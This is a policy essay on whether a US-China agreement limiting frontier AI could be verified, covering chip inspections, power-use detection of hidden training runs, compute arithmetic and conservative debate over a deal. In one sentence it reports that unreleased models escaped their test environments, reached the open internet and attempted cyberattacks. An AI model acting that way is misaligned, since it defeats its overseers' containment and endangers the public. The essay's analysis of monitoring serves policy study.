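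The study presents that result as favourable to inspectors, and technically it is, but it looks much worse politically. The INF Treaty at first allowed 20 short-notice visits a year, to listed military sites. Under a reciprocal agreement, Chinese officials could make thousands of visits a year to private American premises that have nothing to do with AI. In 1997 Republican senators wanted international inspectors to need a warrant to enter chemical plants. Intelligence about which sites look suspicious would reduce the number of visits, but each government would then have to reveal something about how it chose the sites.

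### Checking what the chips are doing

The same chips can train a model and answer users' questions, so inspectors need to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are. The most thorough check on a declared data centre is to repeat some of its work. The operator keeps a record of every job, and inspectors rerun randomly chosen parts on computers that both countries trust. If the results match, the chips probably did what the operator declared. The inspectors then add up the declared jobs to see whether enough computing time is left over for a secret training run.

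This requires the operator to hand over code and model weights, which are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. The trusted computers would report only whether the results matched, but neither government has computers that the other trusts to keep such secrets. Baker and colleagues list building them among the main unsolved problems.

Other methods observe a data centre from outside the chips. Training repeats similar steps, which can leave a regular pattern in the data centre's power use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a method that checks five-minute stretches for signs of training and accepts false alarms in 1% of them, so a single alarm is weak evidence. If a disguised training run set off the alarm in 3% of stretches, it would cause about 86 alarms in ten days, compared with about 29 at a data centre where no training was taking place. A difference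 that large would be unlikely to arise by chance. The study finds that the method defeats most ways of disguising training, and that the others make training slower or less efficient.

That October study partly fills a gap that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) identified in April, when no published work measured how often power monitoring raised false alarms. The paper also reports that software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from a data centre's power use, network traffic and similar readings. The operators in that test were not trying to deceive anyone, so the result does not show how well the software would work under an agreement between rivals, who might.

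Inspectors could also record the data that passes between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device for doing this that both countries could trust, but so far it is a schematic design. Scher and Thiergart suggest the simpler measure of dividing a data centre into groups of perhaps 128 chips and allowing only slow connections between the groups. The chips could still run models that answer written questions, but they could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors could check the cables and leave cameras behind without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the best options if governments need verification soon, although it would hinder legitimate work with images and video.

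Monitoring built into the chips could eventually reveal the most. A chip might count its own operations, keep a protected log, or stop working when its licence ran out. Ansari assessed 20 hardware measures and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. He cites an estimate that operation counters would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough. If companies started now, the counters would be common enough by 2032 at the earliest and possibly not until the end of 2034, well after Trump leaves office. Ansari does argue for a less demanding standard, in which chips need not be impossible to tamper with as long as they show clear signs of tampering, as the seals used by nuclear inspectors do.

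Of the sources of information for verifying an agreement, people are the closest to ready. An agreement could protect and reward employees who report violations, and let inspectors interview engineers. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence as three of their six layers of verification. The other three are security features in chips, devices that record network traffic, and sensors that measure things like power use. Each layer could in principle detect a violation without the others. If three independent layers each missed half of all violations, one in eight would escape all three.

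The layers might be less independent in China than assumed in the arithmetic, because the same government could pressure the data centre, the power company and the staff. An engineer in Shanghai would also risk much more by talking to American inspectors than an engineer in California would by talking to Chinese ones. American data centres can also be tracked through permits, company filings and local news reports. Equal rules could therefore leave China knowing more about American compliance than the United States knew about Chinese compliance, so a skeptical senator would have good reason to ask for more than equal access.

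| Method | Readiness | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and other intelligence | In use | Smaller or concealed sites |
| Chip registry and inspections | Under a year | Access, and chips sold before the registry began |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Ready to set up | Depends on people's willingness to talk |
| Timed signals to locate chips | Two to four years | Security of each chip's key |
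| Rerunning declared work | Needs development | Computers that both countries trust |
| Counters built into chips | About five to eight years, including deployment | Replacing existing chips |

Baker and colleagues are optimistic that all six layers could work, because they found a plausible answer to every problem they identified. But these answers exist only on paper, which makes them weaker evidence than a device that had survived a year of attempts by Chinese and American experts to break it. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect governments to be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

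### How long a forbidden training run takes

Detection takes time, so its value depends on how long the violation lasts. The length of a training run is roughly

*t* = *C* / (*N* × *r*)

where *C* is the number of operations the training needs, *N* is the number of chips and *r* is the number of operations each chip sustains per second. Take a run of 10²⁷ operations, ten times the threshold in Hawley's bill, on chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, as an H100 roughly does. With 10,000 chips the run takes 2.5 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 7.9 years. With 100,000 chips it takes about nine and a half months.

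| Operations needed | On 10,000 chips | On 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 7.9 years | 9.5 months |
| 10²⁶ | 9.5 months | 29 days |
| 10²⁵ | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 10²⁴ | 2.9 days | 7 hours |

Inspectors have a good chance of detecting a secret training run of 10²⁷ operations. A site with 10,000 chips, about the smallest that satellites usually find, would need almost eight years to finish the run and would have to stay secret throughout. A site with 100,000 chips would finish in less than a year, but it would use around 100 megawatts and be hard to hide. The time needed to build it would also give intelligence agencies longer to notice.

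Better algorithms weaken this position every year by reducing the compute developers need to reach the same level of ability. If that amount halved each year, then after three years 10,000 chips could match today's 10²⁷ run in about one year, and 100,000 chips could do it in 36 days. Inspectors who needed six months to confirm a suspicion would catch the smaller site before it finished the run, but not the larger one.

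Better algorithms would also make random inspections less effective. If a certain number of visits gave a 95% chance of finding part of a hidden network, the same number would give a 78% chance if better algorithms let the network shrink by half, and a 53% chance if it halved again. Governments could respond by lowering the limit on training as algorithms improved, but they would then have to monitor many more sites.

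Proposals differ widely on where the limit should be. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of them and found that only four gave a number, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes the lowest. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. Its draft agreement would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for training above 10²². Some models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek-R1, were trained with more than 10²⁴ operations.

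The table shows why such a low limit needs very broad monitoring, since 10,000 chips could exceed it in three days. The draft would therefore require anyone with more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But they cost only about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover many universities and medium-sized companies as well as the leading laboratories.

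A low limit also leaves less room for error. In 30 days, a data centre with 100,000 chips could perform about 10²⁶ operations. If inspectors could account for 95% of that work, the other 5% would be roughly 5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is half a percent of a 10²⁷-operation run but five times the limit in the draft agreement.

Under the draft, inspectors would at first have permanent access to data centres, and monitoring built into chips would later replace some of the inspectors. Governments would also restrict research on better algorithms. These restrictions are even harder to verify, because researchers can work on algorithms with few chips and leave little for satellites to detect, so the draft relies mainly on interviews and whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that checks on what chips are doing would give high confidence only if they covered virtually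 every relevant group of chips.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI and might expose sensitive information, but they accept this because they think a race would be worse. They believe the plan would work technically if governments adopted it today. Most Republicans would probably object to the plan before considering its technical details.

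### What remains possible after detection

Hudson Institute's *A Wary Diplomat's Guide to Arms Control Pitfalls* warns that verification is of little use if it is "just a tool for documenting one side's strategic defeat". *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* finds that the response to violations has probably been the weakest part of verification systems. For example, the United States detected Russia's banned missile years before withdrawing from the INF Treaty, but never got Russia to comply.

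Research on verifying limits on AI has concentrated on detecting violations. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyse how to respond to one. Baker and colleagues list possible responses, including sanctions, export controls and doing what the other country has done. When the evidence is ambiguous, they suggest gradual steps, from requesting an explanation to temporarily shutting down the suspected data centre. These steps seem sensible for a training run that would last eight years, but they could easily take longer than a 29-day run.

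If a prohibited training run is discovered while in progress, the best response might be for the United States to resume its own training. An American lead would make the threat to resume more convincing, because the United States would have a good chance of reaching the same capability first. The options are much worse after the run is over, because nobody can prove that a government has deleted every copy of a model. Destroying missiles is easier to verify, since a treaty can require a country to crush them in front of inspectors.

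Detection can also discourage cheating before it starts. According to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, a rational government cheats only if

*p* × *F* < (1 − *p*) × *G*

where *p* is the chance of being caught, *F* is the penalty and *G* is the gain from getting away with it. If the penalty and the gain are equal, a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter. At 95%, cheating pays only if the gain is more than 19 times the penalty. A government that expected superintelligence to bring lasting dominance might well value it that highly. A government that feared losing control of the system would see much less to gain, so an agreement would be easier to enforce if Chinese leaders took that danger seriously.

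China would also need reassurance, and inspections could provide only some of it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. A president could promise this publicly, but breaking the promise might bring gains far larger than any damage to America's reputation, and the next president might have different aims. Patell and Guest suggest measures such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how a model behaves. They think complete reassurance would be very difficult, but partial reassurance might be enough because rivals do not know whether AI could give anyone the power to threaten their survival.

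This argument gives China another reason to refuse a freeze at current levels of compute, since even perfect inspections would leave China relying on American restraint.

### How AI differs from missiles

The INF Treaty covered 2,692 missiles, a type of weapon both governments already understood. An AI agreement would have to cover many of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips, and negotiators would first have to decide which chips counted. START I needed 124 definitions even though it dealt with familiar weapons.

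New chips are in one way easier to track than nuclear technology. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, while between six and 59 manufacturers make each of the nuclear-related goods that supplier countries control. Most of those chip companies are outside China, but as China makes more of its own chips, American officials would increasingly need access to Chinese factories to count them.

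The United States could destroy its medium-range missiles without harming its economy, but a data centre that could train a banned model might mostly serve hospitals and banks. Closing it would then be expensive, and inspectors would have to separate forbidden work from permitted work on the same machines.

Inspections would also be more complicated because private companies own most American AI chips, whereas governments owned the missiles. The companies would have to let the inspectors in, and they might sue or lobby senators against the agreement. Beijing may not distinguish much between company and state. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts regarded the achievements of Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, as an extension of American power.

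AI inspectors could also do much more damage by stealing what they see than missile inspectors could. If a Soviet inspector studied an American missile, the Soviet Union still had to build one, whereas someone who copied a model's weights would have the finished product. This is why researchers put so much effort into devices that would report only whether a data centre had obeyed the rules. It is also why a hawk could reasonably oppose inspections in American laboratories even if they were the best way to catch China cheating.

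Missiles changed slowly as well. An SS-20 was as dangerous in 1991 as it had been in 1987, so negotiators could write the rules once. A limit of 10²⁷ operations will permit more dangerous models each year as algorithms improve, so someone would need authority to revise it. The Senate might dislike giving that authority to a joint committee with China, but a new treaty vote for every revision would be too slow.

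### What governments could verify today

| Kind of agreement | What the United States would need to check | How well it could check today |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Whether China reports its incidents | Poorly |
| Use | Whether people really make the decisions | Very poorly |
| Testing | Whether the tested model is the one in use | Partly, with cooperation |
| Development limit | Whether anyone trains above the limit, at any site | Fairly well for the largest sites, poorly for others |

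A contact agreement, like the Moscow Treaty, requires so little of the United States that weak verification matters less. Intelligence agencies or whistleblowers might still reveal a serious accident that China had failed to report.

Agreements on how AI is used are the hardest to check. Military software may need only a few chips, and it can change without visible signs. Baker and colleagues limit their methods to work that uses thousands of chips for months, so most of those methods would not help. A promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches therefore depends mainly on each government's interest in keeping it. That interest is strong for nuclear weapons but may be weaker for drones, where a faster machine could win a battle.

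A testing agreement is more promising because both governments would want to show that their models had passed. Each would have to prove that the model tested is the one in use, without letting the other country copy it. Some AI chips can already run an approved program on encrypted data and release only the result. Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute tried this in a pilot with Anthropic, but they expect a capable government could break into current versions. The tests themselves are also immature, as Scher and Thiergart point out, so a confirmed pass might not mean the model was safe. The two countries could start with tests that do not expose the model's weights and accept weaker assurance.

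Whether a limit on AI development can be verified depends mostly on its threshold. The United States has a reasonable chance of detecting a secret training run that needs 100,000 chips for most of a year, but little chance of detecting every run of 10²⁴ operations without the kind of monitoring that the November 2025 draft describes. A high limit would be easier to verify and would not affect most companies, but it would permit more powerful models.

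Baker and colleagues doubt that governments could prevent any particular level of AI ability forever, even with well-verified limits, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models and gain time to prepare defences before others can build equally capable ones.

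## The arguments conservatives make for and against a deal

Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, is now president of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. Shortly before Trump met Xi in May 2026, he went to Beijing as a self-described skeptic of broad cooperation with China. He came home wanting the two governments to coordinate on a few dangers and made his case in *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a column for the conservative website Townhall.

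### Three proposals in conservative outlets

Beall calls his plan a "competition floor". Above the floor, the United States would compete without restraint on chips, models and market share, and tighten its export controls. Below it, the two governments would coordinate on weaponised AI and runaway AI, the dangers Bessent had named. Beall asked the two presidents for one joint sentence acknowledging shared risk, and for an official on each side with the power to arrange the coordination. The September dialogue produced roughly what he asked for. In his column, he argues for a contact agreement but makes no case for limiting American training.

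The plan depends on a distinction that Beall (2025) drew before a House committee the previous summer. He testified that the United States is in one race with China for commercial and military advantage and in another towards superintelligence. In a talk, *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, he described the race to superintelligence as humanity "against our own creations" and said that America must dominate the race with China. A hawk can accept this distinction without becoming less hostile to Beijing. But the same companies compete in both races and use the same chips. Anthropic's Mythos, which Beall considers a national security capability because it can find unknown flaws in every major operating system, came out of the same research as the company's commercial models. A rule strict enough to stop a more dangerous successor would also slow the United States in the race Beall wants it to win.

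In RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century?* (2025), Jason Hausenloy, an independent AI safety researcher, urged Trump to make a deal with China that would stop anyone from building superintelligence but let both countries keep competing over narrower systems, such as those for drug discovery or drones. American agencies would watch for large data centres by their power use and put location trackers on chips, and Trump could threaten cyberattacks on any data centre that broke the deal. Republicans might like such a tough threat, but a reciprocal version would let China threaten data centres in Virginia.

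Patrick Dugan, an independent AI researcher, proposed a "Big Beautiful Treaty" in *Trump Can Totally Reshape AI Race During China Visit. Here's How* (Daily Caller News Foundation). He thinks China's leaders want order above all and pursue superintelligence only because they fear American supremacy. His treaty would set up a joint task force against rogue AI swarms and include a safety pledge on self-improving AI research.

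All three writers work on AI, and none holds office or belongs to one of the institutes that usually advise Republicans on defence. Townhall and the Daily Caller News Foundation also printed notes disclaiming the writers' views. So the columns show that someone can make the argument in conservative language, but they don't show that many conservatives believe it.

Put together, and with the inspections that Reagan's example suggests, their case has four premises:

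1. Runaway AI threatens Americans whoever builds it.
2. The American lead gives Trump a strong bargaining position.
3. A deal with China alone creates no world body.
4. Inspection makes trust unnecessary.

Inspection is the least developed part of the three columns. Hausenloy relies on surveillance, and Beall relies on a threat that both governments share. None of the columns proposes exchanging inspectors.

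### Conservatives who fear AI but don't want a deal

Steve Bannon, a former White House adviser to Trump, shared a stage with Senator Bernie Sanders at an AI rally in Washington on 15 September 2026. Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that both wanted tougher restrictions on AI. Sanders called for a treaty with Xi to pause advanced AI development. Bannon wanted the United States to "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem of artificial intelligence" from the Chinese Communist Party, and then regulate AI at home.

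Bannon had already gone further than most Republicans on AI. In October 2025 he and the broadcaster Glenn Beck signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public supported it. An American ban would not bind Chinese laboratories, so Bannon needs the quarantine to stop China from developing superintelligence too. If it only slowed China down, he would have to choose between lifting the American ban and negotiating with China.

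Religious conservatives have raised similar fears without calling for a deal with Beijing. In May 2025 the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to Trump that they supported developing useful AI tools quickly but opposed building autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody can control. Laffin (2026) is much gloomier. In the Washington Examiner article *America couldn’t govern AI if it wanted to*, he argues that regulating AI requires a shared morality that Americans have lost, so the realistic course is to beat China and "pray that catastrophes are small".

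Senator Ted Cruz put the nationalist view most bluntly when, according to Hausenloy, he said he would rather become American paperclips than Chinese ones. He was referring to a well-known thought experiment in which a badly designed AI turns the whole world into paperclips. Convincing people who share his view that AI could kill them may not be enough to win their support for a deal, since they may still prefer to take that risk with American AI.

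### Who gains from the warnings?

Many conservatives doubt the danger because they distrust the people warning about it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that the company was using fear to obtain rules that its smaller rivals could not afford to follow. Dugan, who favours a treaty, has some sympathy with this view. He writes that anyone who claims to know what a much larger model could do is overconfident and "selling you stock or campaign donations".

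The suspicion is reasonable, because a freeze on training would also keep the leading companies ahead. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower development in the autumn of 2026 (Goldstein and Salib, 2026, *How to Make an AI Deal With China*). A skeptic could see those calls as a request for government protection from new competitors.

But Goldstein and Salib also report that, before those calls, powerful unreleased models had broken out of their test environments, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks. A company's motive for publicising such an incident does not change whether it happened. Some of the people who worry about AI also do not sell it. The historian Ferguson (2026), of the conservative-leaning Hoover Institution, sees one "barely controlled" race among a few companies and another between two superpowers, with only money and physics to restrain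 them. He also sees little sign of an arms control agreement, so his account supports the case that AI is dangerous more than the case for a deal.

### What a leader gives up

The most developed attack on a deal comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, a research institute that favours strong nuclear forces. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China knows it is behind in models and the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up. They expect China to behave as Germany did under the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union did under nuclear agreements. They also think arms control is the wrong tool because, while governments can count and cap missiles, AI is a general-purpose capability and the contest is between industries over chips, factories and talent.

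A simple calculation shows when the leader should still want a deal. Count winning the race as 1, losing it as −1, and a deal that leaves the two countries level as 0. Let *p* be America's chance of winning, *q* the chance that the race ends in a loss of control that ruins both countries, and *L* how many times worse that is than losing. The United States does better with the deal if

*q* × *L* > (1 − *q*) × (2*p* − 1)

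If America has an 80% chance of winning and ruin is ten times as bad as defeat, the deal is better once the chance of ruin passes about 6%. If ruin is only twice as bad, the threshold is 23%. A country with a 20% chance of winning prefers the deal even with no risk of ruin. So Dodge and Hochberg are right that the follower has more to gain, but the leader doesn't necessarily lose.

The possibility of cheating raises the chance of ruin needed to justify a deal. If there is a 30% chance that China secretly breaks the deal and wins, then with the first set of numbers, the United States should sign only if the chance of ruin is above about 8.5%. This calculation leaves out the possibility that China would cheat and then lose control of what it had built.

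*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) concludes that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In the calculation above, restraint is rational only for people who think the chance of ruin is high enough, and many Republicans doubt that it is. Someone who puts the chance at 1% can follow the same logic and reject the deal.

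### Sovereignty in a deal with one country

A bilateral deal avoids the most common conservative objection to international AI rules, because no UN body would interpret it. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that a treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would fail, because Washington could not offer the guarantees that persuade countries to go without the technology. Israel built its nuclear arsenal when American support was uncertain, and South Korea and Japan are considering building their own. A deal between the two leading countries also avoids this problem at first, since it needs no such guarantees to third parties. The article also argues that a treaty would come too late, since hackers already use freely available models. That is a good reason not to expect a treaty to end AI hacking, but a limit on training would apply to future models.

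Other sovereignty objections apply even to an agreement between only two countries. When Sanders arranged a discussion with Chinese scientists in 2026, Bessent objected to foreigners telling the United States how to regulate AI. According to Responsible Statecraft, he wrote that the real threat was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Any shared standard with China would give Beijing part of that power. The Daily Wire's *Bernie Sanders Partners With China in Anti-AI Crusade* presented the discussion alongside accounts of Chinese hacking in Alaska. Opponents of a deal would find it much harder to portray Trump than Sanders as Beijing's partner, but they could reuse these arguments.

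Conservatives have also long feared that treaties can expand the federal government's power to regulate at home. In 1920 the Supreme Court allowed Congress to protect migratory birds under a treaty with Britain, even though lower courts had struck down a similar law that did not rest on a treaty. Senator John Bricker, an Ohio Republican, led a campaign to amend the Constitution to limit the domestic effects of treaties, and in 1954 a version of his amendment fell one vote short in the Senate. The chemical weapons ban revived the fear when federal prosecutors used the law implementing it to charge a Pennsylvania woman who had spread chemicals on a rival's door handle. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that the law did not cover such a local crime.

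Congress can probably regulate frontier AI as interstate commerce with or without a treaty, so the constitutional worry is weaker here. The practical worry is stronger, because a later Congress can repeal a burdensome domestic law, but if it repealed a limit agreed with China, it would also free China from that limit. Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, already warns that European rules and state laws are burdening American developers and weakening the country against China. He would presumably see a cap agreed with Beijing as another such burden.

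Beall answers that early rules prevent worse ones. In Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*, he blamed "regulatory overcorrection" for the country's shortage of nuclear power and recommended sensible federal guardrails now. The comparison works well for conservatives, many of whom regret what happened to nuclear energy, but it does not show that the guardrails need China's consent.

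### Signing without trusting

R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* recommends talking to Beijing but signing nothing. It argues that a treaty can fail because a member leaves or because it stays and cheats in secret, and that AI makes both likely because compliance is hard to check and defecting is easy.

The institute's example of a country leaving an agreement is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. The treaty seemed to work for about a decade, until Japan withdrew. Japan had to give two years' notice, and battleships took years to build, so the others had some time to react. Two years is a very long time in AI. A country could use the notice period to prepare, then train a much stronger model within months of leaving. The other country would need to have kept its own chips and engineers ready,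 so it could recover more easily from the end of a freeze than from the end of an agreement to dismantle data centres.

The worry about secret cheating is harder to answer. The Washington Examiner's *No to an AI armistice with China* points out that China began breaking up many American intelligence networks in the country about fifteen years ago. This matters because intelligence is one of the few means of verification available today. A supporter could reply that inspectors would restore some of the lost access, and that without an agreement China would be free to train whatever it likes and the United States would know even less.

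Inspections again raise the problem of protecting American secrets. An article in War on the Rocks argues that greater assurance of compliance can expose more valuable information, while protecting that information leaves doubts that opponents at home use to demand still more assurance. No design will satisfy every senator, so the negotiators' best hope is a system that a few respected hawks call good enough, as happened in 1988.

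### How China has kept its promises

| Chinese commitment | How others can check | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear inspections at civil sites, 1989 | International inspectors | China admits them to sites it has put on a list |
| Chemical weapons ban, 1997 | International inspectors | China admits them, but Washington has doubts about some research |
| No cyber theft for commercial gain, 2015 | Intelligence and security companies | Theft seemed to fall, but by 2018 American officials said China was breaking the promise |
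| No intention to militarise the Spratly Islands, 2015 | Satellites | China later installed missiles there |
| Purchases of American exports, 2020 | Trade statistics | China bought about 58% of the agreed total during the pandemic |
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons, 2024 | No practical way | Unknown |

Hawks can find plenty of evidence against a deal here. China's record looks better where inspectors visit, partly because China chooses which of its civil nuclear sites are open to inspection, as the United States also does. The Spratly Islands are a more worrying precedent. Satellites photographed China's construction there as it happened, but nobody made China stop, just as nobody made Russia give up its banned missile.

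*The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a prize essay from China Focus, treats the two countries' 2024 promise about nuclear weapons as a modest starting point for cooperation on AI, although outsiders cannot tell whether either is keeping it.

Another risk is that China could suspend AI talks over a separate dispute, as it did with nuclear talks. China held one round of nuclear talks with Biden's officials in November 2023, then suspended them in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

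Republicans often cite distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Mahmood (2026), of the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, told a House committee that China is a fast follower but is weak in capital, talent and chips, so it must compete through illegitimate means. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Chinese officials reportedly defend the practice as a standard technique.

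Chinese companies' distillation of American models shows that they will exploit whatever an agreement leaves open. It is weak evidence about whether Beijing keeps its word, because Beijing never promised to prevent it. Distillation also affects the value of a limit on training, because a company can only copy a stronger model that exists. If American training continues, Chinese companies will keep getting part of the benefit, but if it stopped at a ceiling, they would soon have nothing better to copy.

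### What Chinese officials say about losing control

An agreement would be much easier to sustain if China's leaders feared runaway AI for their own reasons, and recent official language suggests that some do. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers described. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) notes that Beijing's AI safety framework warns of a "self-accelerating trend".

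On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay that went further, warning that an "intelligence explosion" could give AI aims that conflict with what people want, and that humanity might not survive. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers this the starkest such warning from a publication of that standing, according to the survey of Chinese reactions in *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

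Some people take the essay as the journal's own opinion. It does not call for slowing down, and Chinese companies are moving towards what it warns about. According to the same survey, Zhipu, a leading laboratory, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

Beijing has also dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" meant to hold China back, according to the Newsday version of Thorbecke's column. Thorbecke's *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026) reports that, before the September talks, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster warned that discussions of safety could become another attempt at containment. Dodge and Hochberg have nearly the same suspicion about China. Some people on each side think the other uses safety as a trick to catch up or stay ahead.

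### What Beijing would have to do

For a contact agreement to be reciprocal, Beijing would have to tell Washington about embarrassing accidents at Chinese companies. Chinese officials would first have to learn of the accidents themselves, and Thorbecke cites an estimate that China has nearly 1,000 large language models, though only a few are close to the frontier.

A testing agreement would require more. China's leading companies release many of their models for anyone to download, and nobody can recall a downloaded model. The tests would therefore have to come before release, and Beijing would have to block models that failed. The United States has shown it will hold back a company's finished model. China has the power to do the same, but a rule that slowed the release of its open models would hurt one of its most successful exports.

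A development limit would require China to admit inspectors to data centres run by companies and perhaps by the army, and not to retaliate against engineers who reported violations. China would also have to declare all its advanced chips, including those smuggled in despite American controls. Because an honest list would be an admission of smuggling, Washington would probably have to promise not to punish the buyers. Republicans who have spent years pursuing smugglers would hate that promise, but without it China would leave the smuggled chips, which matter most, off the list.

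Enforcement inside China is uncertain too. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, says that Chinese regulators can lack the independence, power or incentives to uphold national law consistently, let alone a treaty. It finds civil nuclear power more hopeful, because Chinese agencies work alongside international inspectors there. However, reactors are few and easy to find, and China wanted other countries to have confidence in them.

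The political demand may be the hardest to meet. Goldstein and Salib argue that China will not accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place. Many Republicans would accept only a deal that keeps it there. A limit that expired after two or three years might narrow the gap, because China would accept second place only temporarily and the United States could refuse to renew if it found cheating. Governments already do this in trade. Tracking People's Daily's *US Factsheet Outlines China's Pledges* lists concessions from the 2025 truce that ran only to fixed dates, such as an American suspension of higher tariffs until 10 November 2026. But each renewal gives both countries a chance to demand something new.

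### Chip controls as the new missiles

Conservatives who credit the INF Treaty to the missiles deployed in 1983 can see chip controls as today's equivalent. Beall offers some direct evidence for this view. Every Chinese official and expert he met complained about American policy in the same order, starting with export controls, before asking to discuss managing risk instead. He adds that the Biden administration's talks in Geneva produced nothing "because there was no leverage".

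That history does not quite fit, because Biden had imposed broad chip controls in October 2022 and tightened them a year later, well before the Geneva talks of May 2024. Six months after Geneva, Xi agreed to the promise about nuclear weapons. Trump had relaxed some controls before China agreed to new talks. So China was already under pressure in 2024, and that pressure had eased in some ways by 2026. A better explanation for the change may be that AI had become more frightening, as Beall also suggests when he says that Mythos "made the stakes real".

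The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* offers a similar reading of the Cold War, in which nuclear negotiations with Moscow achieved nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Nine months later, the two countries had signed agreements on a hotline and a partial test ban. This history reassures Republicans but puts Chinese officials off. China has never been a party to such a crisis, and it concluded from what followed that arms control weakened the Soviet Union and helped bring it down. When Beall mentioned Soviet and American coordination in Beijing, his counterpart replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

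Chip controls are also a less durable source of leverage than missiles. The missiles in Europe were as threatening in 1987 as on the day they arrived, but controls give China a reason to develop its own versions of what it cannot buy. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes China's drive to produce nearly every part of the chip supply chain at home. In R Street Institute's *Congress investigates threats from China’s DeepSeek to U.S. national security*, Thierer doubts that "analog era" controls can contain Chinese AI at all. If he is right, Trump's leverage shrinks each year, which is a reason to negotiate soon.

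China can also retaliate in a way the Soviet Union could not. It dominates the supply of rare earths, which American factories need, and DigiChina noted after the May summit that the truce only suspended China's controls on them. The Next Web reported that both governments had put rare earths and chips in the same negotiation. Stan (2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*) found that licensed Nvidia chips were still not moving four months after the summit, so any American pressure has to come from the more advanced chips that remain forbidden and the machines to make them.

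Beall's case has a tension here, because if China fears runaway AI as much as the United States does, it should cooperate without being forced. Whether force is needed may depend on the agreement: fear may be enough for a hotline, which would require little of China, while Beijing would want something in return for a cap that left it behind. Thorbecke would keep the safety talks separate from the economic contest altogether, because existential risks "can't become bargaining chips".

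### Whether hawks would trade the controls away

Reagan's missiles could lead to a treaty because he had offered from the start to give them up. Few of today's hawks offer a comparable concession. Beall wants export controls to tighten regardless of what happens below the floor. Bannon wants "No chips, no black marketed chips, no free ride off American technology". At an event on export controls in June 2026, Senator Jim Banks described the contest with China as "a moral race for our country" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). People who see the contest that way are unlikely to make concessions. Of the three writers who favour a deal, only Dugan would negotiate over exports, and he says so in half a sentence about coming to terms over Taiwan.

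Trump is more likely to trade chip controls for Chinese concessions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* describes a rivalry managed through bilateral bargaining, in which Beijing can press for looser restrictions and Trump can claim that pressure produced results. But China made no promise about AI safety when he decided to allow sales of the H200 chip. If he relaxed the remaining controls in exchange for a limit on AI development, he would need votes from the senators behind the chip bills.

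Goldstein and Salib propose a way around part of this problem. Washington would threaten to throttle China's AI progress unless Beijing agreed to a mutual limit. In a deal, it could then give up the threatened restrictions and keep the present ones. Hawks could support the threat from the start, since they would be happy to see it carried out. But Moscow held out until Reagan's missiles were in place, and Beijing might also wait to see whether Washington would follow through. By then the new controls would be in force, and Republicans would have to vote to lift them.
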